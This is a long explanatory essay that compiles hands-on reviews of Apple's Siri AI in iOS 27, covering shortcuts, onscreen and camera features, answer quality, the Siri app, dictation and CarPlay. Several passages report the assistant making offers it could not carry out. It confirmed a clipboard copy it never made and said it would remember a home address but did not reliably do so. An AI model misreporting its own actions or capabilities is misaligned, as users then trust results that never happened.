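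Smith called this a "game-changer". He had three shortcuts running, each set up in only minutes, and he recommended trying one that turns on Wi-Fi when the iPhone detects that its owner is home. Velasco had rarely wanted to use the app before, but now considered it an everyday time-saver.

Each time someone asks Siri AI to do something, a model interprets the request and chooses an action, so it may choose differently next time. When someone describes a shortcut, the model produces a sequence of steps that the user can inspect, correct and save. The phone can then repeat those steps without interpreting the request again, and it can start them automatically, as in Smith's Wi-Fi example.

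A shortcut can also pass the result of one step to the next, which Siri AI failed to do with Viticci's screenshot. But the user has to set it up first, so it suits repeated tasks. It wouldn't have helped Smith much when he wanted to find a particular setting once.

Both reviewers mainly praised how easy it was to create shortcuts. Smith doesn't say what his three shortcuts do, and neither he nor Velasco mentions how often Apple Intelligence built one incorrectly.

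### Pogue's 125 requests in September

David Pogue used the betas all summer, then gave the finished version 125 requests to see how often it got things right and published the results. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes his verdict that the new Siri is "a life changer" and can replace most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude.

In his Six Colors post, Jason Snell gives no score. He mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures", and says the failures show that Apple needs to connect Siri AI to more apps, including Health. The MacRumors forum tester had already listed health and workout data as inaccessible in the first beta.

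Pogue reported failures as well as successes, but he chose the requests himself after a summer of learning what Siri AI could do, so someone new to it would probably have more trouble. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recommends Pogue's list because it helped show him what else to try. After years of using the old Siri, Christoffel was used to asking for little more than reminders, timers, music and messages.

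Snell's summary doesn't cover Wong's photo rotation or the trouble with settings, so it doesn't show whether Apple fixed either. Apple was still working on the shortage of third-party actions in November, and support for long chains of actions was also still to come.

In the diary he published later in September, Pogue gives one example of an action that worked perfectly. After a waiter used Pogue's phone to take a photo of him and his wife, Pogue said "Send this to Nicki". This time Siri AI identified both the picture and the recipient correctly, and sent it to her.

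Most of the requests in the diary, however, were for information, including the ones that failed. Siri AI couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, although it did find his pictures from Apple's headquarters. When he asked for the nearest food, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked government building. Pogue had also picked a busy day to show off Siri AI's potential.

Other users of the released version found its actions less dependable. The podcaster podfeet (2026), who relies on Siri during long walks, writes in *Siri Successes and Failures* that it has become "very hit or miss" since iOS 27. Podfeet also reports that Siri AI took only a second or two to find proof of a donation made more than a year earlier. In November, Persaud (2026) still reported "inconsistent bugs around how and when it works" in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*.

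Even simple actions can be slow. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the new Siri "*really* capable", but he has to wait several seconds for it to pause audio. He remembers the old Siri being at least a little faster.

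## Questions about the screen and through the camera

Siri AI can also save time by letting users explain less. With onscreen awareness, they can say "translate this" without copying any text, and with Siri mode, they can ask about an object in front of the camera without describing it.

### What the screen adds to a request

When a user says "Add this to my calendar," Siri AI has to determine from the screen whether "this" means a restaurant, a concert or a date in a message.

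On the day of Apple's announcement, Willison inferred that Apple would do this with vision models, which are language models that can also interpret images. He pointed out that makers of existing apps would then not have to write special code for Apple Intelligence. The July reviews are consistent with his inference. Siri AI read text in Instagram and LinkedIn, which Apple doesn't own, but the reviewers don't say whether the apps' makers had added any support for it.

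If Willison is right, Siri AI should be able to read a message in the Gmail app once the user has opened it, even though it can't search for that message. Smith, whose main email app is Gmail, doesn't mention trying this. Questions about the screen also shouldn't depend on the on-device index, so they could work before the phone has finished building it.

### Suggestions, hashtags and a Mandarin profile

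Velasco was the most enthusiastic about onscreen awareness. He writes in Tom's Guide that when he was reading an email or exchanging texts, Siri AI offered, without being asked, to create a calendar invitation for the time and place under discussion, and he could accept with one tap. iPhones have long recognised dates in messages and offered to create events from them, so this is a big advance only if Siri AI can piece together a plan from several messages, and Velasco doesn't quote the conversations.

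Velasco also had Siri AI collect the hashtags from an Instagram post, which is an easy task for a language model. He used to copy them by hand, which he called a "total time suck". He reports no failures with either feature, but he doesn't say how often he used them.

Techlicious's reviewer had a more mixed result when asking Siri AI to translate a LinkedIn profile written mostly in Mandarin. Siri AI offered a button that opened the translated text in Apple's Translate app, rather than showing the translation immediately.

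Siri AI had therefore interpreted the request correctly and passed the right text to another app. Language models can usually translate text themselves, so Siri AI had presumably used a Translate app action instead of letting the model answer. Techlicious found this less smooth than Circle to Search, an Android feature that lets people select anything on the screen and look it up immediately, but "not bad at all" for a first attempt. The extra tap matters little for one profile, but it would annoy someone who reads in a foreign language every day.

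### The motorway from Gaeta to Rome

Viticci's example of onscreen awareness came from his trip to Gaeta. According to a November post on MacStories, he can use Siri AI in Italy because he has an American Apple Account and a US region setting.

On the way to Gaeta, Google Maps had sent him through narrow mountain roads that he disliked. Before driving home, he tried Apple Maps, which recommended the same roads. Without leaving the app, he swiped down from the top of the screen and typed that he wanted to go from Gaeta to Rome, didn't like "this route" because of the mountains, and wanted to use the autostrada, the Italian motorway, as much as possible. He was willing to spend more time and to drive a little further south to reach another entrance.

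Siri AI suggested joining the A1 motorway at Cassino or, further away, at Capua, then heading north to Rome. It warned that this would take longer but didn't say by how much. It also planned a route with several stages, which Viticci opened in Maps. He reported in MacStories that joining at Cassino made his drive more comfortable.

The reply mistakenly told him to head "slightly south" towards Cassino, which is north-east of Gaeta. Viticci had suggested going south himself, so the model may have repeated his assumption. The error did no harm because Maps gave him the directions.

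Viticci presents this as a success for onscreen awareness and for Siri AI's connection to Maps. The connection to Maps clearly helped, since he didn't have to enter the new route himself. But Siri AI may not have needed to see the screen, because he had typed both ends of the journey, his objection to the route and the kind of road he preferred. A chatbot that couldn't see the map could have given the same advice. Mayo's request to add a place from Maps to his calendar is a better test, because Siri AI had to get the place from the screen.

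He was also pleased that Siri AI handled a mix of Italian and English, although Apple had announced support only for English. Apart from the place names, "Autostrada" was the only Italian word in the request. As he says, large language models can generally handle several languages, but this request hardly tested that ability.

### How Siri mode works

The Camera app has a Siri mode alongside Photo and Video. The user swipes to it, points the phone at something and taps the shutter button, and Siri AI analyses the picture. On iPhones with Camera Control, a button on the side of the phone, holding it down opens Siri mode directly. The iPhone 15 Pro doesn't have this button, so opening Siri mode takes a few more steps.

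The technology behind it is called Visual Intelligence, and an earlier version was already on the iPhone. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 brings another very welcome improvement to Camera Control on iPhone* explains that in iOS 18 and iOS 26, a quick click of Camera Control opened the camera, while a long press opened Visual Intelligence separately. People who pressed slightly too long opened Visual Intelligence by mistake. In iOS 27, both presses open the Camera app.

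*Visual Intelligence Is Coming to the iPad's Camera App* (Voorhees, 2026) describes two ways to use a picture. Siri AI first describes the whole scene. The user can then circle an item to search for it on Google, on Amazon or in other apps that support Visual Intelligence. Voorhees was writing in November about an iPad beta, but he says the iPhone works the same way. The two methods could give different results for the same object, because a model that can't name a product from memory might still find a matching picture in a shop's catalogue.

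They may also differ in what leaves the phone. A commenter on MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27* asked which parts run on the device and which need Apple's servers. Wong says in Gizmodo that requests for world knowledge go to Private Cloud Compute, and naming a stranger's boat would seem to be one. A search on Google or Amazon presumably also sends those companies at least part of the picture.

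Siri mode works on one photograph at a time. Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC*, based on rehearsed demonstrations in June, warned that the new Visual Intelligence "is no Gemini Live", referring to Google's feature for talking about a live camera view. Hill nevertheless listed "Real-time Visual Intelligence" third among the seven features she recommended in Tom's Guide. Answers may come fast enough to feel immediate, but Smith, Wong and Viticci all describe taking a photo first.

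### A ship, an actress and a Tiki cup

Viticci was walking to dinner in Gaeta when he saw a huge ship docked in front of the restaurant. He held down Camera Control and took a photo. A few seconds later, Siri AI correctly identified the ship as the *Palinuro*, a three-masted training ship of the Italian Navy. He asked more questions on the spot and later continued the conversation in the Siri app.

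The MacStories reviewer would normally have taken a picture, started a new conversation in ChatGPT, uploaded the image and typed a question. He estimated that this would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, compared with five for Siri AI.

Those figures are estimates, and he doesn't say that he tried ChatGPT on the same ship. Most of the difference comes from the manual steps, not from the models' speed. Siri mode doesn't need a typed question because it identifies what is in the picture by default. The gain over iOS 26 is probably smaller than over ChatGPT, since a long press of the same button already opened Visual Intelligence in that version.

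Wong was watching a clip from the comedy *Malcolm in the Middle* on his MacBook and couldn't place one of the actors. He photographed the laptop using Siri mode on his iPhone, and Siri AI correctly identified Tania Raymonde. He then asked about her recent roles. The iPhone's onscreen awareness couldn't have helped because the clip was on a different device.

Smith tried Siri mode on the widest range of subjects. It recognised a hexagonal pen from the Japanese retailer Muji and gave the size of its nib, but it failed to recognise a Tiki cup from Ikea that he called unique. It also helped him identify a type of plant and add the dates on a poster to his calendar.

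The pen and the cup both came from large international chains, so the brand alone doesn't explain why Siri AI identified one and not the other. The pen may have had its nib size printed on it, in which case Siri AI only had to read it. It may also have read the *Palinuro*'s name, since ships usually carry their names on the hull, and the title of Wong's clip, if that was in the photo. None of the reviewers says whether any such text was visible. Siri AI could be much better at reading names than at recognising objects without them.

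Smith's review in Engadget also gives few details of the failure. Siri AI may have called the object a Tiki cup without knowing where it came from, mistaken it for something else or given up. Failing to name the shop would be a minor fault, but a confident wrong answer would be worse. Smith doesn't mention circling the cup to search for it either, which might have worked.

Velasco had a good experience with a related feature in Apple's Wallet app. He photographed a receipt, the app read the items, and he could assign them to different people or split the total. As with Smith's poster, the phone turned printed text into something it could work with, though the Wallet feature doesn't use Siri mode.

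### Why the saved steps mattered more

None of these reviewers was impressed that a phone could identify a ship or read a poster. ChatGPT could already answer questions about pictures, and Viticci had been using it for that. He thought Apple's models were not as good as GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users had in July, but he asked why he would open a separate chatbot if Siri AI could give him a comparable answer "more comfortably". Velasco praised Siri AI for sparing him tapping and typing, and Techlicious's reviewer marked it down for the one step it added.

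By Viticci's estimates, trying Siri AI first can save time even if it often fails. Siri AI takes five seconds. If ChatGPT takes 20 seconds, using it only when Siri AI can't answer is faster on average than using it for every question, as long as Siri AI fails on fewer than 75 per cent of his questions. If ChatGPT takes 30 seconds, that limit rises to about 83 per cent.

This only works if he notices the failures. Smith knew what his cup was, and Wong could easily look up an actress. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar plant may not realize the answer is wrong, and if they want to know whether the plant is poisonous, saving 20 seconds isn't worth much. Smith doesn't say which plant he photographed or whether he checked the result.

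The reviews give little evidence of how often Siri mode is right. They report three correct identifications (the ship, the actress and the pen) and one failure (the cup). These are not a random sample of what people might photograph, because reviewers choose examples that make a good story. Even a random sample with the same results would give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent for the success rate. The evidence for onscreen awareness is even weaker, because the reviewers mostly describe successes and only Techlicious's translation clearly required the user to do more than ask.

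The finished iOS 27, released in September, included Siri mode. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026), a guide published two days after the release, says that people can use the mode to identify plants, animals and food, among other things. Apple also advertises nutritional information about a dish in front of the camera. This is harder than naming the dish because a photo doesn't show every ingredient or the exact portion size.

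In November, Voorhees wrote that Visual Intelligence worked "really well" for recognisable products. That fits Smith's success with the pen, though it doesn't show whether the released version would identify his cup. Voorhees also admitted that he had trouble remembering to use the feature.

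## Conversation, general questions and wrong answers

After Siri AI named the actress in Wong's photo, he could ask about her recent roles in the same conversation. In a guide written before the autumn release, MacRumors told readers to expect "full back-and-forth conversations" with the new Siri, and the July reviewers largely agreed that Apple had delivered them.

### Keeping the thread

To follow a conversation, an assistant has to work out what words like "those" or "the game" refer to. Chatbots usually do this by giving the language model the earlier messages along with each new one.

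Techlicious tested follow-up requests with alarms, which its reviewer sets a couple of minutes apart to get out of bed. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on the 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri AI named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on too when asked.

Old Siri could have turned on the 7:30 alarm, because that request gave the exact time. Techlicious says it would have lost track of the conversation as soon as the reviewer stopped naming times, so it would already have failed at the question about other alarms. This is an untested prediction, but the reviewer had spent a couple of weeks comparing the two assistants.

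The same reviewer asked about World Cup results. Old Siri responded to such questions with a card of web links, but Siri AI answered directly. The reviewer then asked how many red cards there were "during the game", and Siri AI answered that too, although the question didn't say which game. Techlicious doesn't give the answer or say whether the reviewer checked it, so the example shows only that Siri AI understood the question.

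Siri AI can also understand a complaint without fixing the problem, as it did when Viticci objected to his incomplete list of overdue reminders.

### Recipes, basketball and trivia

Wong mostly used Siri AI to look things up, as he would with ChatGPT or Gemini. He writes in Gizmodo that it found a shrimp scampi recipe from Preppy Kitchen, so he didn't have to see the site's ads. When he asked how Jalen Brunson had led the New York Knicks to their first basketball championship in 53 years, it gave a summary and a short chart of statistics from Wikipedia.

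Mayo now takes trivia questions to Siri AI first. In *The New Siri AI* he calls it "strong at world knowledge" and says it can replace other chatbots for his everyday use. He finds it much quicker to summon than the ChatGPT app. It also usually understands him when the iPhone's dictation gets some of his words wrong, presumably because the language model can infer his meaning from the rest of the sentence.

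Christoffel describes himself as a casual user who treats AI mostly as a replacement for search. He most wanted the new Siri to have world knowledge, and after that a conversational interface. He was satisfied with both, and noted that the old Siri could answer questions only on subjects Apple had chosen to support.

None of the reviewers thought the answers were better than a chatbot's. Mayo says nothing Siri AI does is cutting-edge. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, a hands-on review from June, finds "no real magic" in the technology but praises how well it gathered information and responded.

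### Length and speed

The answers that reviewers quote or describe are short. Siri AI's advice on Viticci's drive from Gaeta to Rome, reproduced in MacStories, is two sentences and about 50 words long. That length suits someone about to drive, but the advice left out how much time the detour would add, so he would have had to ask.

The reviewers disagree about speed. Smith called the new Siri "smarter and faster" in Engadget, while Techlicious's reviewer found it "a touch slower" than the old one, though not enough to be annoying. Neither gives timings. Techlicious's judgement deserves more weight because its reviewer compared the two versions of Siri directly, whereas Smith also thought iOS 27 made his whole phone feel faster.

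For Techlicious, questions that needed the web took slightly longer than others, which is unsurprising because Siri AI has to fetch information first. Heer's several-second wait to pause audio on the released version is harder to excuse, because that request needs nothing from the web.

### False answers and weak sources

Techlicious's reviewer had not caught Siri AI making things up "even once". But people usually notice an invented answer only if they already know the truth or look it up, and the reviewer doesn't say how many answers they checked. Even 100 correct answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who asked ten questions a day would get about two wrong answers a week.

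Wong got wrong answers, although the only one he describes is the confusion between his girlfriend and his sister. He thought Siri AI was less likely than other chatbots to invent things when it drew on his mail, messages and notes. That is plausible because the model can work from the text it has found, but this doesn't help if the search returns the wrong text or none. Wong still worried that he would one day "blindly trust it" and regret it.

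Viticci gives the clearest example of a wrong answer to a general question. When he typed a question asking for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, Siri AI named an EP (a short album) from two years earlier. It answered correctly when he asked aloud.

Viticci couldn't explain the difference. Siri AI may have sent the two versions to different models or run different web searches. Language models also often generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even when nothing else changes. He would have had to ask several times each way to find out whether typing made the answers worse.

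Wong also complained that some of the "facts" Siri AI took from the web came from sites he didn't consider reputable. He didn't name the sites or say that the facts were wrong, but a user who doubts a source has to check the answer elsewhere, which removes most of the convenience. Viticci found that the panel for an answer's sources was sometimes empty, so users couldn't always check where an answer came from.

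### Offers that Siri AI couldn't keep

According to Mayo, Siri AI tells users when it can't fulfill a request. Viticci found it less reliable. For example, it asked him to confirm a clipboard copy that it couldn't make.

The language model probably wrote the offer without the system checking that it could perform the action. Viticci lost a few seconds and knew at once that the copy had failed. The MacRumors forum tester had a worse experience when Siri AI said it would remember which of two addresses was home but didn't do so reliably. A user who believes this may not discover the mistake until the phone gives directions to the wrong house.

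Wong's failed attempt to rotate a photo is different because Apple's list of actions included rotating photos, but Siri AI itself hadn't claimed it could do so.

### "Uh oh, something went wrong"

Viticci wrote in July that Siri AI "very often" replied "Uh oh, something went wrong" instead of answering, with no explanation of what had failed or why. Sometimes he got the error when he asked a question aloud, then got an answer when he typed the same question a few seconds later.

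He guessed that this error and others were linked to longer requests and Apple's larger cloud model, but he couldn't test this. Siri AI doesn't show when it is taking extra time to reason, as ChatGPT and Gemini do, and it has no setting for how long the model thinks. He called its interface a "black box", which he considered fine as long as everything worked.

In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a tester on Apple's developer forum reports asking "When is the next Friday the 13th?" several times and getting the "Uh oh" error message each time. Other simple questions also failed, and restarting the phone and checking the network connection didn't help. A second user had seen the same problem since the first beta and had found no solution.

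In July 2026 the answer was 13 November, which a phone can work out from its calendar. If only long, difficult requests caused the error, this question should not have triggered it. The tester assumed that the phone would handle it locally, but Siri AI may have sent it to a server, and nothing on the screen would have shown that.

Asking again worked for Viticci but not for the forum tester, so Apple may be using one error message for at least two faults, such as an overloaded server and a faulty installation.

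An Apple engineer asked whether the problem remained in beta 4, released on 20 July, and requested a bug report. The tester filed one. When the tester later asked for news, the engineer said Apple couldn't discuss individual reports on the forum, and the thread ends without a fix.

Siri AI abandoned Smith's questions about settings without giving a reason, which had much the same effect on him as the error message. In both cases the user can't tell whether to rephrase the question, try again later or give up.

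### How good Apple's models are

Of the July reviewers, Viticci compared Apple's models most directly with the competition. He wrote that they felt "like models from two years ago" and were far behind Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, two of the most capable models of the time. He also thought Siri AI felt very early compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even when people used those only as chatbots.

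Smith was more positive, writing that Siri AI had "caught up substantially" with its rivals but still had a lot of catching up to do. The reviewers wanted different things from Siri AI. Mayo wanted answers to trivia, which many models can provide, while Viticci spent his first weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In September, Viticci still called Apple's models "subpar" and couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge questions.

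A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a published score, could show how far behind the models are. Viticci says they trail badly on benchmarks, but his source is a Reddit post.

Apple published only comparisons with its own earlier models. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers to those of the 2025 server model, and scored them about 36 per cent higher for overall satisfaction and 21 per cent higher for following instructions. AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored roughly 10 per cent higher than AFM 3 Cloud for satisfaction with text answers and 14 per cent higher in mathematics.

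These are large gains, but from a low starting point. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that by Apple's own figures the 2025 server model was comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Scout and worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Apple's graders never compared the new models with any other company's, so its percentages don't show how they compare with GPT-4o or the leading models of 2026.

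Apple promised to publish more benchmarks in a technical report later in the summer. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI article published before iOS 27 came out, still listed the benchmark performance of AFM 3 Core Advanced as undisclosed. There seem to be no reliable public scores comparing Apple's 2026 models with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so Viticci's estimate of a two-year gap remains one experienced user's impression.

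### Choosing another company's model

In July, ChatGPT was the only alternative for users who found Apple's models too weak. The Siri app starts with Siri AI but lets users switch to ChatGPT at any time (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 9to5Mac).

Techlicious's reviewer wanted to use Claude instead and wrote that Apple had promised a choice of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok as the model behind Siri, but only ChatGPT appeared in Settings. Apple's promise seems to have been only a rumour. Two days after Apple's announcement, Pritchard (2026) asked in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* what had happened to the rumoured option to add other chatbots. He considered it an important omission.

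Apple's developer page *What's new in iOS 27* says developers can use models such as Claude and Gemini through the same programming framework as Apple's own models. The maker of a recipe app, for example, can build a feature on Claude, but this doesn't let iPhone owners choose Claude for Siri.

But the rumour had some basis. On the day iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described hidden code that a researcher known as "pdfu" had found in the system. One mechanism, Model Delegation, would let Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT.

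The code apparently also goes beyond extensions: an app could replace the server model that Siri AI itself uses, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Siri-Unterbau*, an article on the German site ifun.de. An extension lets the user put a question to another company's chatbot. Replacing the server model could also change how Siri AI interprets requests and chooses app actions, which is closer to what Techlicious's reviewer wanted.

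Nicolas adds that Apple had not made either possibility available to the public. Despite the MacRumors headline, people who installed the finished iOS 27 in September had the same choice as the July testers, between Apple's own models and ChatGPT.

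## The Siri app, voice, writing and driving

iPhone users can reach Siri AI more easily than ChatGPT, though Apple's models may be weaker. They can say "Siri" or "Hey Siri", hold the side button, open the Siri app, or swipe down from the top center of the screen and type. The swipe is new, and the reviewers disagreed about it.

### One box for search and questions

The swipe opens a box called "Search or Ask", which replaces the iPhone's Spotlight search, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Typing an app's name brings up an option to launch it, and typing a question brings up a short answer from Siri AI. Pulling down on the answer opens a text field for a follow-up, with a plus button for adding a picture or document.

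Before iOS 27, the search gesture worked only on the home screen, so someone reading a web page had to return there to search the phone. This had bothered Viticci for years. He wrote in MacStories that search was now "only a swipe away" in any app, and that the search box could distinguish a request to open an app from a question.

Smith, writing in Engadget, found the same gesture "a bit cramped", noting that a swipe from the right of the top edge already opens Control Center, the panel of quick settings, and a swipe from the left opens notifications. He hoped he would get used to the third option. Until iOS 27, a swipe from the middle, which now opens Siri AI, also opened notifications. Hall (2026), in *iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory*, traces that habit to 2011, when Apple introduced Notification Center.

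Smith's complaint will probably matter less over time, because a wrong swipe wastes a second and people learn new gestures. The benefit Viticci described should last. But merging search with the assistant may not suit everyone. One reader commented under the MacRumors guide that they had gone back to searching in Safari's address bar because the new Siri didn't search online for them.

### What the Siri app keeps

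The Siri app stores past conversations, which users can search, rename, pin or delete in bulk. Velasco compared the history to the one in Google's Gemini app. Siri's history syncs through iCloud, so a user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. An Apple Watch can also suggest returning to a recent conversation.

Smith noticed that the Siri app doesn't show requests for timers and other simple tasks. Moren (2026), in *First Look*, a preview for Six Colors, says the same about turning on lights and playing podcasts. He thinks the phone handles these requests itself, and he was glad not to have a dozen saved conversations about his tea timer.

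The app keeps one-off questions. Moren found it strange to see his question about the average height of Norway's World Cup team stored alongside a long conversation about building a news feed for a website. He also found several blank entries called "New conversation", which he deleted by hand because the app had no filter for them.

The Siri app keeps all conversations forever by default. In Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, Hill describes finding her late-night questions and half-finished drafts in a list that had synced across her devices. She recommends changing Keep Conversations in the Siri settings from Forever to 30 days or one year. She doesn't say whether pinning a conversation protects it from deletion.

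Hill's advice matters because Apple's best-known privacy promise doesn't cover this history. Private Cloud Compute is supposed to discard a request after answering it, but the conversation stays on the user's devices and syncs through iCloud. A question about a medical symptom may therefore remain in the app permanently, where anyone with access to the unlocked phone might find it.

### Faults in the app

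Smith thought the app had "plenty of room to improve". When he uploaded an image, the app showed neither a thumbnail nor a confirmation, so he tried the same image several times without getting a result. He couldn't tell whether the upload had failed or Siri AI had received the picture and done nothing. He expected Apple to fix this easily.

The fault may affect only pictures that users attach inside the app. Moren calls the camera's Siri mode a front end for the Siri app, and Viticci photographed the *Palinuro* that way and later found the conversation in the app without trouble.

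Viticci was much harsher about the rest of the app, which he called "a bit of a mess" in MacStories. Conversations stuttered as he scrolled. When he typed, letters sometimes failed to appear and autocorrect stopped working. The panel that lists an answer's sources was sometimes empty.

He also disliked several things that seemed to be design choices. He couldn't select text in an answer, which makes it awkward to copy a single address or name from a long reply. The app had no folders for conversations. It can show them as a list or a grid of cards, and he turned off the grid immediately because he couldn't scan it quickly.

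Apple could fix the stutter and the typing delays before September without changing the design. Viticci was more worried about the design and predicted that some of Siri AI's limitations would remain for another year.

In the introduction to his September review, Viticci still refers to a "barebones Siri chatbot app". Moren had also used the word "barebones" in July. The word fits the missing folders and text selection, but it doesn't show whether the app still stuttered or displayed empty source panels. Viticci also calls iOS 27 the fastest and most stable version of iOS he has tested, but he says this had been true since the first beta. He was complaining about the Siri app during those same betas, so his praise for the system doesn't show that Apple had fixed the app.

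### Voice and dictation

Users can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is and how fast it speaks. Smith welcomed this because he finds most voice assistants too cheerful or too slow. Viticci thought the new voices sounded great, especially when they read out or summarised notifications.

The adjustable voice is available only in American English, with one male and one female option, according to Engadget. Siri AI supports eight varieties of English, including British, Indian and Australian. A Londoner like Smith presumably has to choose between a British accent and a voice he can adjust.

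The expressive voices also require the stronger on-device model, so an iPhone 16 running iOS 27 will not have the voice that Smith and Viticci praised.

Apple says the same model makes dictation more accurate and adds capital letters, punctuation and formatting as the user speaks. Smith found dictation significantly better at punctuation and formatting. He also reported that the phone transcribed long, multi-speaker voice memos faster and far more accurately than before.

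Mayo disagreed. He wrote in *The New Siri AI* that Apple's dictation "still feels a bit behind", although Siri AI usually understood him anyway. He may have had a phone without the stronger model, or been comparing Apple's dictation with its competitors' while Smith was comparing it with dictation in iOS 26.

Mayo was describing requests to Siri AI, where the language model can make up for a misheard word. In a dictated text message, the wrong word stays unless the user corrects it.

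### Write with Siri

Write with Siri lets people draft and edit text almost anywhere they type. They can describe a thank-you note and get a first draft, or ask Siri to make an existing email friendlier or shorten it to three sentences. Siri AI can also comment on their writing, and it checks spelling and grammar as they type, including in most third-party apps.

Smith considered it a significant improvement on Apple's earlier writing tools because he no longer had to switch between interfaces to polish a draft. Moren, who is happy to write his own messages, found it intrusive. Whenever he put the cursor in an empty text field, a "Write with Siri" button appeared above the keyboard and shrank to an icon only when he began typing. He called the prompt "a little bit aggressive" and wished he could turn it off without disabling Siri altogether.

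In Mail and Messages, Siri AI can also imitate the way the user normally writes to a particular person. In Apple's example, someone who usually sends their manager short bullet points gets a draft in bullet points. Smith, whose main email app is Gmail, regretted that this didn't extend to apps from other companies.

A model needs examples of someone's writing to imitate their style, and Apple's own apps contain plenty. The restriction is similar to the one on searching mail. None of these reviewers quotes a draft that Siri AI wrote in their style, so readers can't judge how close the imitation is.

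### In the car

CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone through a car's display, is a demanding test of the voice assistant because a driver can't safely type or read a long answer. Velasco had rarely used Siri while driving because it could handle only basic commands. According to his Tom's Guide preview of the public beta, he dictated his first thoughts about a car he was testing to Siri AI, and a few minutes later told it, "Go back to that note and add this detail."

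Siri AI worked out which note Velasco meant, found it, and added the new detail without losing the old text. It also rearranged the note under a title with a bulleted list. The note was ready to read on his iPhone once he parked.

This is one of the better results from July because Siri AI had to both find something and change it. The search was probably easy, though, since Velasco had dictated the note only minutes before and Siri AI could have succeeded by opening the newest one. Still, it failed to pick the newest item with Viticci's screenshots and Techlicious's payments. Language models are also good at reorganising text.

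Velasco complained that Siri AI couldn't look up live traffic conditions, but he doesn't quote his question or the reply. Apple Maps already shows live traffic, so Siri AI may have lacked an action for retrieving it. Drivers are likely to want traffic information more often than a neatly formatted note.

Moren had a similar success on a long drive by himself. He wanted an old episode of *The Rest Is History*, a podcast he didn't subscribe to, and knew only that the episode was about the American Revolution. After a pause, Siri AI said it had found one, and it played the episode when he said "Play that." He wrote in *First Look* that he would never have attempted this with the old Siri.

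Moren could hear at once that he had the right episode, but other mistakes are harder to catch by ear. On another occasion, he asked when a neighbour would be back from holiday. Siri AI found the right text message but wrongly told him that it gave no return date. A driver who hears only the spoken answer cannot catch this mistake by reading the message, as someone looking at the phone can.

### Kaycee Hill's seven features

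Hill recommends seven features in her longer guide for Tom's Guide, after three weeks of testing according to the headline and one week according to the subheading. In order, they are:

| Feature | What Hill recommends it for |
|---|---|
| Siri app | returning to earlier requests and pinning frequent ones |
| Reframe | correcting an awkwardly framed photo |
| Visual Intelligence | adding the date on a photographed poster or invitation to the calendar |
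| Message backgrounds | generating a picture to go behind a particular chat |
| Extend | adding more scenery around the edges of a photo |
| Shortcuts | building an automated routine from a description |
| Nutritional insights | judging a photographed meal, without an exact calorie count |

She called Reframe the "biggest game-changer" in iOS 27 and said a few sceptical friends had installed the update just to get it. She said it extends the picture and re-centres the subject, which sounds more like Extend. According to Moren, Reframe separates the subject from the background and changes the perspective, as if the photographer had moved the camera. Velasco used it to show more of the side of a BMW.

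Moren got odd-looking results when he changed the angle too much. Smith found that the feature reproduced text poorly and could turn people into blocky figures like those in 1990s video games.

Reframe is a photo-editing tool that people use without asking Siri AI anything. Apple's June press release lists the Siri app, Visual Intelligence and nutritional insights as parts of Siri AI, but puts photo editing and image generation under a separate heading for other Apple Intelligence features. Hill's confusion is understandable, because Moren also noticed that Apple now uses the Siri name for much of what it used to call Apple Intelligence. Hill's enthusiasm for Reframe is a good reason to try iOS 27, but it is little evidence of how well Siri AI works.

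Hill's shorter guide for Tom's Guide is more useful for that purpose because all three of its recommendations involve asking Siri AI to do something. She suggests searching for photos by description, copying the caption of an Instagram post, and opening an email about an appointment and saying "Copy this to my calendar." The last had become her favourite shortcut. She reports no failures in either guide, but both are mainly instructions and give few details of her own attempts.

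## How the reviewers' verdicts differ, and why

Hill's guides tell readers what to try first. Most of the other July reviewers also judged Siri AI as a whole, and their verdicts range from "practical but plain" to "Apple f\*cking cooked". Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors on the company's third-quarter earnings call that early users' reviews had been "phenomenal". A TidBITS writer who had also been using the beta responded "From who?" in *Apple's Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026).

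### "Practical but plain"

In Engadget, Smith judged Apple's AI by what he thought Apple was trying to do, which was to address "genuine friction points" in everyday phone use and leave writing film scripts and coding complex apps to others. He thought Apple was succeeding, for instance with timers and shortcuts.

He was a little disappointed that so few of the features were remarkable, but he thought this made sense if Apple wanted to concentrate on the new Siri and, he assumed, its reliability. He thought Siri AI had a lot of catching up to do and left open whether it could compete with the leading AI companies. "For now, it kind of works," he wrote, and he preferred that to waiting another year for a more capable Siri.

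If Apple gave up spectacular features to make ordinary ones dependable, failures on ordinary tasks are a more serious complaint than the plainness in Smith's headline, and a better reason for caution. Smith ran into several such failures, including when he asked about settings and when he tried to upload pictures.

### The warmer verdicts

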